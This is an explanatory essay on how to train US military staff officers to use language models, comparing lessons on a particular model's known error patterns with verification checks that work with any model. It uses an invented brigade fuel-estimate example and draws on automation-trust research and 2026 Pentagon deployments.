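# Training military staff to use language models: teaching one model's known errors or checks that work with any model

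## Language models in staff work and two ways to train their users

Training military staff to use language models means teaching officers and their assistants to get useful drafts from these programs and to catch errors in the drafts. A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. All of them can produce false sentences that read as smoothly as true ones, so staffs need a way to tell the two apart. Trainers can teach the errors that testers have found in the current model, or they can teach checks that work with any model, such as opening the document a draft cites. The choice matters more in the United States because staffs there do not keep the same model for years.

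### What a staff does and where the models come in

The commander of a US Army brigade, a formation of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers, relies on a staff to work out details such as how much fuel a move will take and which roads will bear the trucks. The staff is divided into sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and a few other fields. When higher headquarters assigns a mission, the sections establish what the order requires, and each writes an estimate for its field, covering what the brigade has, what it will need and what could go wrong. The planners then draft several courses of action, or alternative plans for the mission, play each one through against likely enemy reactions, and recommend one. Once the commander has decided, the staff writes the order, and it keeps revising its estimates during the operation.

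Most staff work is reading and writing against a deadline. A language model can condense a long order into a page, draft an estimate, or propose courses of action for planners to debate. An error in one document can carry over into the next. If a summary omits a line of the order, the estimate will probably omit it too, and the planners will base their courses of action on that estimate.

The US Department of Defense gives its people access to commercial models through a portal called GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, described ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, as intended for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can upload files and create "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot set up for one recurring job. A logistics section could create one for its supply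 estimates. Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, noted that the tool can be used with controlled unclassified information, which can be sensitive and is not for the public, but is not secret.

Some of this use is already routine. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reported that Pentagon officials have used the portal to produce reports to Congress. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, reported that a task force is using the portal to rework procedures for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. One official, speaking anonymously to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, had told subordinates to run every product through AI at least once before bringing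 it in. Staff in an office like that cannot avoid the models' errors by not using the models.

Commercial models also run inside classified systems. The most prominent of these is the Maven Smart System, data-analysis software from Palantir, which the Pentagon's AI chief says has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can do it with AI in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar's company sells the software, and the saving may not come from language models alone. But if the figure is even roughly right, the remaining planner has about 14 seconds for each strike, and the 49 colleagues who might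 have noticed a mistake no longer work on the plan.

### A supply estimate with two errors

In an invented example of the training problem, a brigade logistics officer has until evening to write a fuel estimate for a three-day cross-country move. The officer gives a language model the order and the vehicle list. Within a minute, the model produces a draft that is well laid out and mostly sound but contains two errors.

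One error is an invented source. According to the draft, loaded fuel trucks can use a certain secondary road. The reference given is an after-action report from an earlier exercise, but no such report exists. A model that is not searching a library writes references the way it writes everything else, based on what such text usually looks like, so the title, unit and date can all be plausible.

The other error is a wrong fuel consumption figure. The draft lists the brigade's diesel use as 30,000 gallons a day and gives no source. The correct figure for these vehicles over this ground is 45,000. At the draft's rate, the brigade would need 90,000 gallons for three days, but it would burn that much in two. It would be 45,000 gallons short, or 18 loads of the Army's 2,500-gallon fuel truck.

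These errors do different kinds of damage and need different remedies. The wrong fuel figure will stop vehicles on the third day. The invented report may do no harm, because the road may well carry the trucks, but the staff wrongly believes it has evidence of this. Anyone who looks for the report will find that it doesn't exist, but the fuel figure has no source document to look for, so somebody has to redo the calculation.

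### Reliance and the errors it leads to

Reliance means acting on a model's output. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, as when the officer sends the request for 90,000 gallons up the chain. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output. An officer who once caught a model inventing a report might throw away a whole draft, including a correct vehicle count and timetable, and spend the evening rewriting it. Under-reliance is less safe than it looks, because it uses up hours that a staff seldom has, and a tired officer can introduce a mistake where the draft had none.

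Training should produce calibrated reliance, which means accepting output when it is likely to be right and checking or rejecting it when it is not. If a model gets a certain sort of figure right 99 times in 100, an officer who accepts such a figure without a check may have relied on it sensibly even if it turns out to be wrong, depending on the stakes. A one per cent chance of error probably justifies checking the number that decides whether the brigade can move on day three, but probably not a line in a routine summary.

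A trainer therefore cannot tell from a single case whether someone's reliance on a model is well calibrated. The trainer needs many cases, with right answers as well as wrong ones. If every draft in the test is wrong, a course that merely makes officers suspicious of everything will look like a success, because they will reject every draft and nobody will notice that they would have rejected good ones too.

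A further distinction, from research on automation in aircraft cockpits, is between errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the officer orders 90,000 gallons because the draft recommends it. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it. Suppose the same tool ends each estimate with a list of expected shortages. Working from 30,000 gallons a day, it lists no fuel shortage, and the officer, who has come to expect a warning of any problem, does not check whether fuel will run short.

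Omissions are hard to address in any training that tells people what to look for in an answer. An officer can see a doubtful reference on the page and become suspicious of it. But the officer will notice a missing warning only by already knowing that answers to this sort of question tend to go wrong, or by having some idea of the right answer from elsewhere.

### What each kind of training would teach this officer

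The first kind of course teaches the known errors of the model in service. For example, testers might put many logistics questions to the model, compare its answers with correct ones, and find two groups of cases in which it errs unusually often. It might invent reports when a user asks for precedents from exercises, and apply fuel rates for road marches to movement across country. Each of these is a failure pattern, a describable group of cases on which one model does badly. The course turns the description into error cues, which are features of a question or an answer that signal that this model is likely to be wrong. For the invented report, the cue might be a reference to an exercise without a document number. For the fuel figure, the cue is in the question itself, because the officer knows before reading the draft that the move is across country.

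An officer with this training reads the draft quickly, stops at two lines, checks those and accepts the rest. The course has improved the officer's mental model, meaning a user's working beliefs about when the system is right or wrong. If the list is good, this saves considerable time, but the officer learns nothing about errors the testers missed.

A course on checks would leave out the testers' findings and drill verification habits, which are checking routines that do not depend on which model produced the answer. Two of them fit this case. Source checking means opening the document cited for a claim to confirm that it exists and supports the claim. The officer checks each of the draft's references and cannot find the source for one of them. An independent estimate is an answer that the user works out before seeing the model's, or without using it. Before opening the draft, the officer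 multiplies the number of vehicles of each type by their hourly cross-country fuel consumption and by the hours of movement, adds up the results and gets about 45,000 gallons a day. The draft's figure of 30,000 then stands out at once, as does the missing warning about the third day.

Neither habit requires the officer to know anything about the model. Both take time even on the parts of the draft that are right, because the officer has to open the genuine references too and do the full calculation even when the model's figure is correct. The independent estimate also assumes the officer can still do a fuel calculation unaided.

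With this draft and this model, staff trained either way would catch both errors, and a commander short of time might reasonably choose the quicker training. That choice is harder to defend if the model behind the tool changes next month and the new one makes different errors.

### How the models in US service changed in 2026

For training purposes, a model update is any change of the model behind a tool, from a new version of the same product to a model from another company. US forces both planned and underwent such updates in 2026.

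On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old" and directed its digital and AI office to work with vendors to put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release. Willingness to meet that schedule was to become a primary criterion in buying models. Managers of AI programmes were also to insist on designs in which one component can replace another at commercial speed. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight told contractors that it expected the department to give more weight to how often suppliers update their products when choosing among them.

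The same memorandum asks the services for plans on hiring and "talent development", but it sets no date by which users should learn what has changed in a model that is 30 days old. A course on known errors would have to be updated within those 30 days or while staffs were already using the model. Testers would need to find the new model's failure patterns, and instructors would need to rewrite the lesson.

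Thirty days is an aim, and bringing in new suppliers has so far taken longer. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. Officials said at the time that other models would soon follow, but Grok and ChatGPT joined it on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later, as Vincent reported that day. Since then, users have been able to choose from three families of models. For an instructor, this has much the same effect as an update, because two officers at neighbouring desks can put the same question to different models, and a list of Gemini's errors may help only one of them.

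The largest change was in the classified systems, where Claude had been used, including as part of Maven. Early in the year the department decided to stop using it. In March, when Claude was supporting operations in Iran, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected that it would take more than a month even to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent also quoted Michael as saying that he wanted several suppliers because the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week".

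On 11 October Sankar said on CBS that the replacement had already happened, with no operational impact. He speaks for a contractor whose own product had contained Claude, though his account agrees with Michael's timetable. Stan reports no measurement to support the claim of no operational impact. One would be useful, because staff officers who had learned over months where Claude tended to slip were now reading drafts from other models. According to Sankar, the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build applications on these models choose which one to use. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. An instructor can't learn from these preferences which of the models gets a fuel rate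 wrong.

The number of people these changes reach has grown quickly. About three million military and civilian workers have access to the portal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). It had 80,000 users at its launch and 1.5 million by the middle of June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*), then almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) appeared in late September. The counts may not measure the same thing. Constantin calls the 1.5 million daily users, while Hale, writing five days later, describes them only as workers who use the platform, which seems the more cautious reading. For training, the half a million "power users" in Harper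 (2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*) may be the more relevant group, and retraining each of them for one hour would take about half a million working hours.

Some instruction is already under way. On 23 July, members of the GenAI.mil task force taught sailors of the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii to build AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Gemini was then the only family of models on the portal, but less than six weeks later there were three. If the instructors had included a lesson on Gemini's particular errors, it would not have covered the other two.

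## The case for teaching the known errors of the fielded model

There is a good case for teaching the errors of the model in use, even when models change this often, because staff are short of time. An officer with an hour left to finish a 40-line estimate cannot open every reference and redo every sum, so some lines will go forward unchecked whatever the training. But errors tend to cluster, and an officer who has been taught where can spend the hour on those lines and read the rest quickly.

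*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) measured this clustering in school mathematics, using 4,900 problems grouped by 49 curriculum standards. It excluded one standard with an accuracy of zero, which would have skewed the comparison. On five of the others, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo got at least a third of the problems wrong. Those five accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors, compared with about 10 per cent if the errors had been spread evenly across the standards. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one such standard, which accounted for 11.2 per cent of its errors. Neither model is current and staff questions are more varied than school ones, so the clusters in a logistics section's work could be larger or smaller.

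A general warning that the model makes mistakes is much less useful than knowing where it makes them. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied a computer aid for pilots flying into icing conditions. They argued in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* that operators who know only a system's overall reliability cannot decide case by case whether to follow it. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, describe an earlier laboratory study by Wiegmann in which some participants agreed with an aid about as often as it was supposed to be right. This can make people less accurate than if they accepted every answer. If an aid answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80 per cent of the time, someone who agrees with it on a random 80 per cent of questions will be right on only 68 per cent.

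General vigilance also tends to fade when a system is usually right. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people over-relied more on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied. An officer whose model gets 19 out of 20 drafts right rarely sees an error that would be a reminder to keep checking. A cue about a known error at least gives that officer something specific to look for.

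### Roots in research on trust in automation

Researchers made much the same argument about autopilots and warning systems long before language models. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed why people rely on machines too much or too little, and distinguished three ways trust can fit a system. Calibration is the match between trust and capability, much as in calibrated reliance. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. An officer who gives every line of a draft the same moderate trust may be about right on average, but has poor resolution and specificity, because the model is not equally reliable on the vehicle count and the cross-country fuel rate.

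Lee and See's idea of resolution comes from a 1999 technical report by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman, which set out a model of trust in decision aids and its implications for training. Cohen later applied this work to a decision aid for helicopter pilots. Lee and See take from the report the idea that people trust a system more appropriately when they can distinguish the contexts in which it does well from those in which it does badly.

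Lee and See accordingly advise teaching operators the system's expected reliability, the mechanisms that govern its behaviour, its intended use, and how situations affect what it can do. Some of this would apply to any language model. An instructor can explain why such programs produce plausible but false references without knowing which one the class will use. But the instructor needs test results for that particular model to give its expected reliability on fuel estimates, or to say which kinds of movement lower it. Lee and See called their guidance tentative, and they were writing about automation in general.

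They also wanted training to take account of gossip, since operators pick up beliefs about a system from one another. This may be the best practical argument for a tested list. Staff officers who use a model every day will swap stories about its mistakes whether or not they are taught about them. They will mostly repeat the mistakes that were funny or embarrassing. A wrong fuel rate is neither until trucks run out of fuel, so officers are less likely to warn each other about it.

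The research closest to soldiers' tasks is *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which reports three studies of target detection. Students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill and judged, with an automated aid, whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. This suggests that a staff officer who understands one of a model's mistakes may keep using the rest of the draft. However, the explanation also made students rely on the aid when they should not have. A lesson that makes errors understandable without showing how common they are could therefore lead officers to rely on the model too much.

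Two experiments on air traffic tested training about the situations in which a tool is unreliable. In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) gave air traffic controllers an aid for spotting aircraft on conflicting courses. It worked very well in normal traffic and less well when some aircraft left their flight plans. Controllers trained to know this trusted the aid less in those scenarios, as intended. In general they were also more likely to accept its judgements without question, which was mostly the right thing to do. Yet they performed no better overall than the untrained group, and they had become more willing to report conflicts, whether real or not.

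Woroch and colleagues found a clearer benefit, but only under pressure. They recruited 16 volunteers at a Federal Aviation Administration research centre, none with experience of the job. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to reroute five flights around a storm while watching for congested airspace and answering messages. In most scenarios a tool recommended routes, and their quality depended on which of two algorithms it was using and on the flights' direction. Everyone learned that the tool's reliability would vary. Half also saw three slides on when to trust it and kept a reference card.

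When side tasks were few, the two groups did equally well. Participants could look up the details of any route after a three-second wait, and those without the card had time to compare routes themselves. When side tasks were frequent, the group with the card chose better routes, as the argument from scarce attention predicts, and this took very little teaching. The result needs repeating because each group had only eight people. The experimenters had also made the tool's reliability follow a rule short enough to fit on a card, and a language model's failures are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern.

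### The training clause in the Political Declaration

Governments have accepted the principle of training people on the systems they use. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the United States presented a set of non-binding commitments on military AI. By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed them, according to the Lieber Institute (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. By October 2024, close to 60 had. Kahn and colleagues quote the clause on training, under which states should ensure that people who use military AI, or approve its use, "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to let them judge in context when to use the systems, and to reduce the risk of automation bias, or over-reliance on automation.

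The words "those systems" favour teaching about the model in service. An officer could hardly understand its limitations sufficiently without learning what it gets wrong. But the clause covers every kind of military AI, including systems that change much less often than a commercial chatbot, and it doesn't specify the content of the training. A state could probably claim to meet it with an hour on how language models in general invent sources. The clause therefore gives some support to lessons on a particular model but doesn't require teaching a list of its errors.

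### How testers turn errors into a lesson

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, were the first to carry out the whole process, from finding a model's weak areas to teaching people about them. Stringham and colleagues later described it as a pipeline, a fixed series of stages, each supplying the material for the next. For the logistics section in the earlier example, it would run as follows.

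Testers begin by marking the model's answers to a large set of labelled cases, which are questions with known correct answers. These are fairly easy to prepare for fuel consumption or bridge weights, but a question that asks for a course of action has no single correct answer, so the method suits some staff products better than others. The questions should also be new to the model. Mozannar and colleagues point out that testing a model on cases from its own training data would overstate its performance. Testers who borrowed worked examples from published Army manuals would run that risk, because the model may have been trained on them.

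Next, the testers group the cases. They can use existing labels, such as the type of supply or terrain, as Stringham and colleagues did with the curriculum standards. Alternatively, a program can convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar cases lie close together, and search for groups of similar cases where users should behave differently. Mozannar and colleagues used a program of this kind, which set a minimum and a maximum size for each group and required most of its cases to call for the same decision, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. They also recorded when people relied on the AI before any training, and looked for groups where changing that behaviour would improve results. By this standard, the lesson should leave out weaknesses that officers already allow for.

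Each group then needs a description in words. In Mozannar and colleagues' procedure, a language model drafts one from cases inside the group. The program looks for counterexamples, such as a case that resembles the description but lies outside the group, and the language model revises the draft. For the logistics section, the first draft might be "fuel calculations". That would also cover fuel calculations for road marches, which the fielded model gets right, so the revision would be "fuel consumption for movement across country". The same research group had previously asked people to work out such descriptions themselves. Only half got them right, and that half did significantly better on the task.

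An instructor turns the description into a guideline. Stringham and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on "linear equations in one variable", where the guideline is to avoid using the model for such equations. A staff could choose a milder guideline, such as "If the move is across country, work out the fuel yourself." An officer must be able to tell when the description applies without already having the answer. "Questions on which the model picks the wrong fuel rate" would be accurate, but an officer would need to know the right rate to recognise such a question.

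Finally, the learners practise deciding whether to rely on the model for a given question, then find out whether they were right. The practice set should include cases that fit none of the patterns, because people can apply a guideline too widely. Stringham and colleagues included such questions in their test for this reason. A logistics class would need road marches mixed in with the cross-country moves, or it might learn to distrust every fuel figure. Results from the full process are mixed so far. Mozannar and colleagues improved accuracy on an image task but not on exam questions, while Stringham and colleagues found that teaching helped people predict a language model's errors.

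### Coverage and error ratio

A large test will turn up more patterns than anyone can learn, so the testers have to choose. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures. Let W be all the cases the model got wrong, C all those it got right, and G the cases that fit a pattern. With vertical bars for the number of cases in a set, and ∩ for the cases that two sets share:

coverage(G) = |G ∩ W| / |W|

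error ratio(G) = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers for each right one among cases that fit the pattern. An error ratio of 1 means the model is wrong in half of those cases, 0.5 means a third, and 0.33 means about a quarter.

Suppose the testers put 1,000 logistics questions to the model and it gets 100 of them wrong. They consider four patterns, with these invented results:

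| Pattern | Cases | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel for movement across country | 60 | 36 | 24 | 36% | 1.5 |
| Requests for precedents from exercises | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25% | 1.0 |
| Any question that needs a calculation | 500 | 70 | 430 | 70% | 0.16 |
| Conversion from imperial gallons | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4% | 4.0 |

If the testers considered only coverage, they would choose "any question that needs a calculation", which covers 70 of the 100 errors. An officer who followed that cue would check half of all the answers, find nothing wrong in 430 of the 500 checks, and probably soon stop checking. If the testers considered only error ratio, they would choose the conversion from imperial gallons, which the model got wrong in four of five cases. But a class that learned this cue perfectly would avoid only four errors in 1,000 questions. Five cases are also too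 few to be sure of the pattern, so the testers should try more conversions before teaching it.

The first two patterns do reasonably well on both measures. Together they cover 110 questions. An officer who checks those answers and spots every error finds 61, compared with about 11 from checking 110 answers at random. The remaining 890 answers still contain 39 errors, or about one in 23. Whether an officer can accept them unchecked depends on what the answers are for.

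No single threshold suits every use. Stringham and colleagues treated an error ratio of 0.5 as high enough in their own tests, but they note that 0.33 may deserve a warning in a field such as medical diagnosis, and they recommend setting thresholds with the people affected. A commander might want a low threshold for ammunition and a higher one for routine summaries. One of their methods for grouping errors also multiplies the two measures into a single score. Using the numbers above, cross-country fuel scores 0.54, requests for precedents 0.25, the gallon conversion 0.16 and the calculation questions 0.11.

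Coverage also depends on what people ask. A brigade that moves almost entirely by road will meet few of the model's errors about cross-country movement, even if the model makes them just as often when asked. The test questions therefore need to roughly match the mix of questions the staff asks, so somebody has to collect real questions first.

### What the case assumes

The case for teaching known errors depends on four assumptions that need to be tested against the evidence: that the model's errors follow patterns worth teaching, that testers can find these patterns, that officers can remember and apply them, and that they stay true for as long as officers use them.

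Patterns in a model's errors may become rarer as models improve, as they did between the two models tested on school mathematics. If the few remaining errors are scattered among hundreds of kinds of question, they can still be serious, but an instructor will have no short list of patterns to teach.

Where patterns do exist, testers can find only those that their questions bring out. A test of only fuel problems would never reveal that the model invents exercise reports. A pattern also won't help much if its description is vague. "Complex problem solving", an example from Stringham and colleagues, might cover many errors and a great many right answers.

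The officer then has to recall the cue late at night, weeks after the course, and recognise that the question at hand fits it. Stringham and colleagues note that five patterns are a heavier burden than one. The participants in the air traffic experiment had their rule on a card beside them, and staff officers could use a card too. It would help them less with recognising the cue than with recalling it, since an order may describe a move that is partly on roads and partly off them.

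The fourth assumption is the least likely to hold in US service, where the models change often. An officer with an outdated list of errors may keep recalculating cross-country fuel figures that the new model gets right and skim the lines it now gets wrong.

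## The case for teaching checks that work with any model

An outdated list of errors fails because it describes a model that the staff no longer uses. Officers who check a draft against the facts don't depend on such a list. They can calculate how much diesel the brigade's vehicles will burn, or confirm that a cited after-action report exists, without knowing which errors the model tends to make. The same checks therefore work from a new model's first day in service.

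The checks also work on errors that nobody knew about. Testers have to discover that a model invents exercise reports before an instructor can teach officers to watch for them, but anyone who searches for an invented report won't find it. Officers who use different models, such as Gemini and Grok, can take the same class. An officer who always opens the references will also open those in a polished, plausible draft that raises no suspicion. A new model does not make the checks obsolete, but whether busy officers keep doing them, and how much time they take, are separate questions.

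### Support from military writers

Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, makes a version of this case in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Hay wants the Army to train leaders to question an AI system's recommendations and to carry on when it is wrong or unavailable, just as units already practise with map and compass in case GPS fails. The comparison fits checks that work with any model, because a soldier who can read a map doesn't need to know the faults of a particular GPS receiver. Hay offers no test of such training, but asks the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres, because nobody knows the full extent of over-reliance on AI in units under combat stress.

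One brigade of the 101st Airborne Division has used AI tools during a rotation at such a centre, at Fort Polk in Louisiana. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the results for the Modern War Institute. The staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. They also found wrong unit designations, time and distance calculations off by 30 to 60 minutes, and control measures (the named lines and points that coordinate units on a map) that did not exist in the original order. The captains write that section chiefs caught these errors because they "refused to treat AI output as validated", which the captains credit to training and discipline. They want every brigade to name a validator for each class of product before it adopts the tools.

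This account comes from people who took part, and it includes only the errors that somebody noticed. It does show that officers can catch quite different kinds of error, from an invented name to a wrong travel time, by distrusting all output equally. A short list of cues might have missed some of these errors.

Another argument is that checking is becoming a larger part of the job. Another essay for the Modern War Institute cites a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 knowledge workers in which generative AI shifted critical thinking from gathering information to verifying it. If staff work is changing in the same way, instructors have good reason to drill verification as they once drilled writing estimates.

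### Plans and forecasts have no answer key

An argument from the Army War College goes further by addressing the parts of staff work for which nobody could write a list of errors. People usually decide whether to trust a system by looking at its record. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, accepts this for systems that classify objects, describe current conditions or summarise information. If a program identifies a vehicle as a tank, people can check the sensor data, and over many cases they learn how often the program is right.

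According to Pfaff, a record helps least when the output is about the future. Nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work or what the enemy intends, and the answer may remain in dispute afterwards, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious pattern. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, such as how much fuel the brigade needs, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. The question of whether the enemy will contest the brigade's move is closer to a mystery.

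Testers cannot find a model's failure patterns in plans and forecasts, because they have no correct answers to mark against. Checks that work with any model are limited for the same reason, since a forecast has no source to open and no true figure to recalculate. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) therefore recommends neither kind of course. It proposes that commanders judge how well the whole arrangement of people, tools and data fits its surroundings, by asking whether it presents conditions intelligibly, produces plausible explanations and revises them as reports come in.

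Verification habits can still test the facts a plan depends on, such as the state of a road or the time a column needs to cover it, but they cannot show that a plan built on correct facts is a good one. The Fort Polk brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that the staff did not use AI to develop courses of action, which avoided this problem. Some of the time the tools saved on orders went into war-gaming.

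### Source checking

The officer with the fuel estimate starts by marking every claim in the draft that has a reference. For each one, the officer looks for the document, reads the passage that is supposed to support the claim, and checks whether it applies to this move. The officer can't find the after-action report on the secondary road, so he or she asks the brigade's engineers whether the road can bear loaded fuel trucks.

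*Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes how writers of Army manuals at Fort Leavenworth started using generative AI. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, said in Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* that the most common hallucination they see is an invented source. He gave the example of a 1994 *Military Review* article by a Colonel Jones, which the writers would look for and fail to find.

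Checking that a cited document exists can miss most bad citations. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models legal questions without internet access and had one of them, GPT-5.4, classify the 5,140 numbered laws and rulings that the answers cited. Of these, 53.2 per cent were correct, 45.2 per cent were real but did not support the claim, and 1.6 per cent did not exist. A reader who only confirmed that each source existed would have caught about one in 29 of the bad citations. Nonexistent documents may seem the most common error partly because they are the easiest to notice. Legal experts who checked a sample agreed with GPT-5.4's classification of bad citations in 91 per cent of cases. By that classification, GPT-5.4 cited correctly about 90 per cent of the time and the worst model 23 per cent, so the proportions in a staff's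 own tool could be very different. The logistics officer should read the cited passage, because a genuine report on the same road might describe empty trucks in August.

Source checking does not help with the fuel figure or the missing warning of a shortage, and it misses errors in the source itself. If the draft correctly cites an outdated table of fuel rates, the reference will look sound.

### An independent estimate with a set gap

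Before opening the draft, the officer picks out the figures on which a decision depends, works out a rough value for each and writes it down. For daily fuel use, that is the 45,000 gallons calculated from the vehicle list. The officer also notes the largest acceptable difference from that value, say 15 per cent. A daily fuel figure in the draft below 38,250 or above 51,750 gallons will then trigger a review.

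The draft's figure of 30,000 is a third lower than the officer's estimate, so the officer checks both. The estimate may be the wrong one, perhaps because some of the tracked vehicles will travel on transporters. In this case, the officer compares the inputs and finds that the draft used the rate for road marches.

Writing the estimate first matters because people's estimates tend to move towards an answer they have already seen. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) cites research by Lorenz and colleagues in which social influence made people's estimates converge without making them more accurate. An officer who reads "30,000 gallons" and then does the sum may settle on a low fuel rate without noticing. Deciding in advance how large a gap requires a review has a similar purpose, because a difference of a third is easy to explain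 away late in the evening, when a review would delay the request.

The size of the gap is a compromise. With a 15 per cent gap, a draft figure of 40,000 gallons would pass, and the brigade would end the third day 15,000 gallons short, or six truckloads. A narrower gap would catch this error, but it would also trigger reviews whenever the officer's rough arithmetic was slightly off. One sensible rule is to base the gap on the fuel reserve. If the brigade carries fewer than six spare truckloads, the officer needs a narrower gap and a more careful estimate.

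This routine is also the best suited to catching omissions. An officer who lists the expected shortages before reading the draft will see that the draft leaves out fuel. The same routine works for a summary of an order, if somebody first reads the order and lists its tasks.

The routine still has two weaknesses. An officer who makes the same mistake as the model gets the same wrong answer, and the agreement looks like confirmation. The routine also treats surprising but correct answers as suspect. Pfaff describes how Ulysses Grant took Vicksburg after leaving his supply lines behind, against accepted principles and beyond what his subordinate William Sherman thought possible. A staff that had first written down a conventional estimate would have flagged that plan. However, a difference from the estimate triggers only a review, which is reasonable for a plan that abandons its supply lines.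 Pfaff concedes that Grant's decision may have been a gamble.

### Recalculating key figures

An officer who has already read the draft will find it harder to make an independent estimate, but can still recalculate the draft's figures. To recalculate a figure, the officer finds the numbers used to calculate it, checks each against a table or record, and repeats the calculation in a spreadsheet.

The order of these steps matters in the fuel example. The draft's total for the move is 90,000 gallons, which is the correct product of 30,000 and three. An officer who repeats only the multiplication will miss the error. The officer finds it by asking where the 30,000 came from and looking up the cross-country rate.

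Language models can also get arithmetic wrong. Military Strategy Magazine reported that experiments at the Army War College, with staff officers from US Army Northern Command, found language models lacking in valid and reliable computation. Pfaff explains that a planning tool without computational and geospatial functions will guess at a movement rate when a user asks for one. These problems apply to particular tools, and a model that can run code will usually multiply correctly. But a travel time may look the same in the finished draft whether the model calculated it or guessed it, so the officer has to recalculate it to check. Even a model that calculates correctly can use the wrong inputs.

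Recalculation catches errors in arithmetic and units, and it catches wrong inputs when the officer traces them to their source. It usually misses whatever the draft left out. If an engineer company joined the brigade yesterday and its bulldozers are not on the vehicle list, the total can be too low even when every input in the draft is correct and the arithmetic is right.

### Asking what would show the answer wrong

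Some claims come with neither a source nor a calculation to check. For these, the officer can write down what evidence to expect if the claim were false, then decide who could look for it and, before they look, what the staff will do if they find it. For example, if the claim is that the secondary road can take fuel trucks, the evidence against it might be a bridge with a weight limit too low for a loaded truck, or recent imagery of a washed-out stretch. The officer can ask for the bridge rating and the imagery that evening.

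The same routine can catch a wrong fuel estimate that the other checks missed. A brigade that expects to burn 30,000 gallons a day could agree to review its request if it burns more than 36,000 on the first day. It will actually burn 45,000, leaving another 45,000 in its supply. That is enough for the second day, so the logistics section has about a day to bring up more before vehicles stop.

For questions about the enemy, it may be the only one of these checks that applies to the conclusion itself. Pfaff opens the monograph with an imagined case in which a program flags an odd spacing of armoured vehicles in a valley. The soldiers in the operations centre suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defences. They look for electronic signals, supply vehicle movements and communication patterns that would fit one explanation or the other. The most useful signs are those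 that only one explanation predicts, because signs that fit both will make the staff more confident without helping them decide which is right.

A language model can help here without much risk by writing questions for the staff to answer. The executive officer of the Fort Polk brigade used one to write awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the fire support if the main effort broke through 30 minutes early. Because the staff answered them itself, a poor question from the model would have wasted a minute but not put a poor answer in the order.

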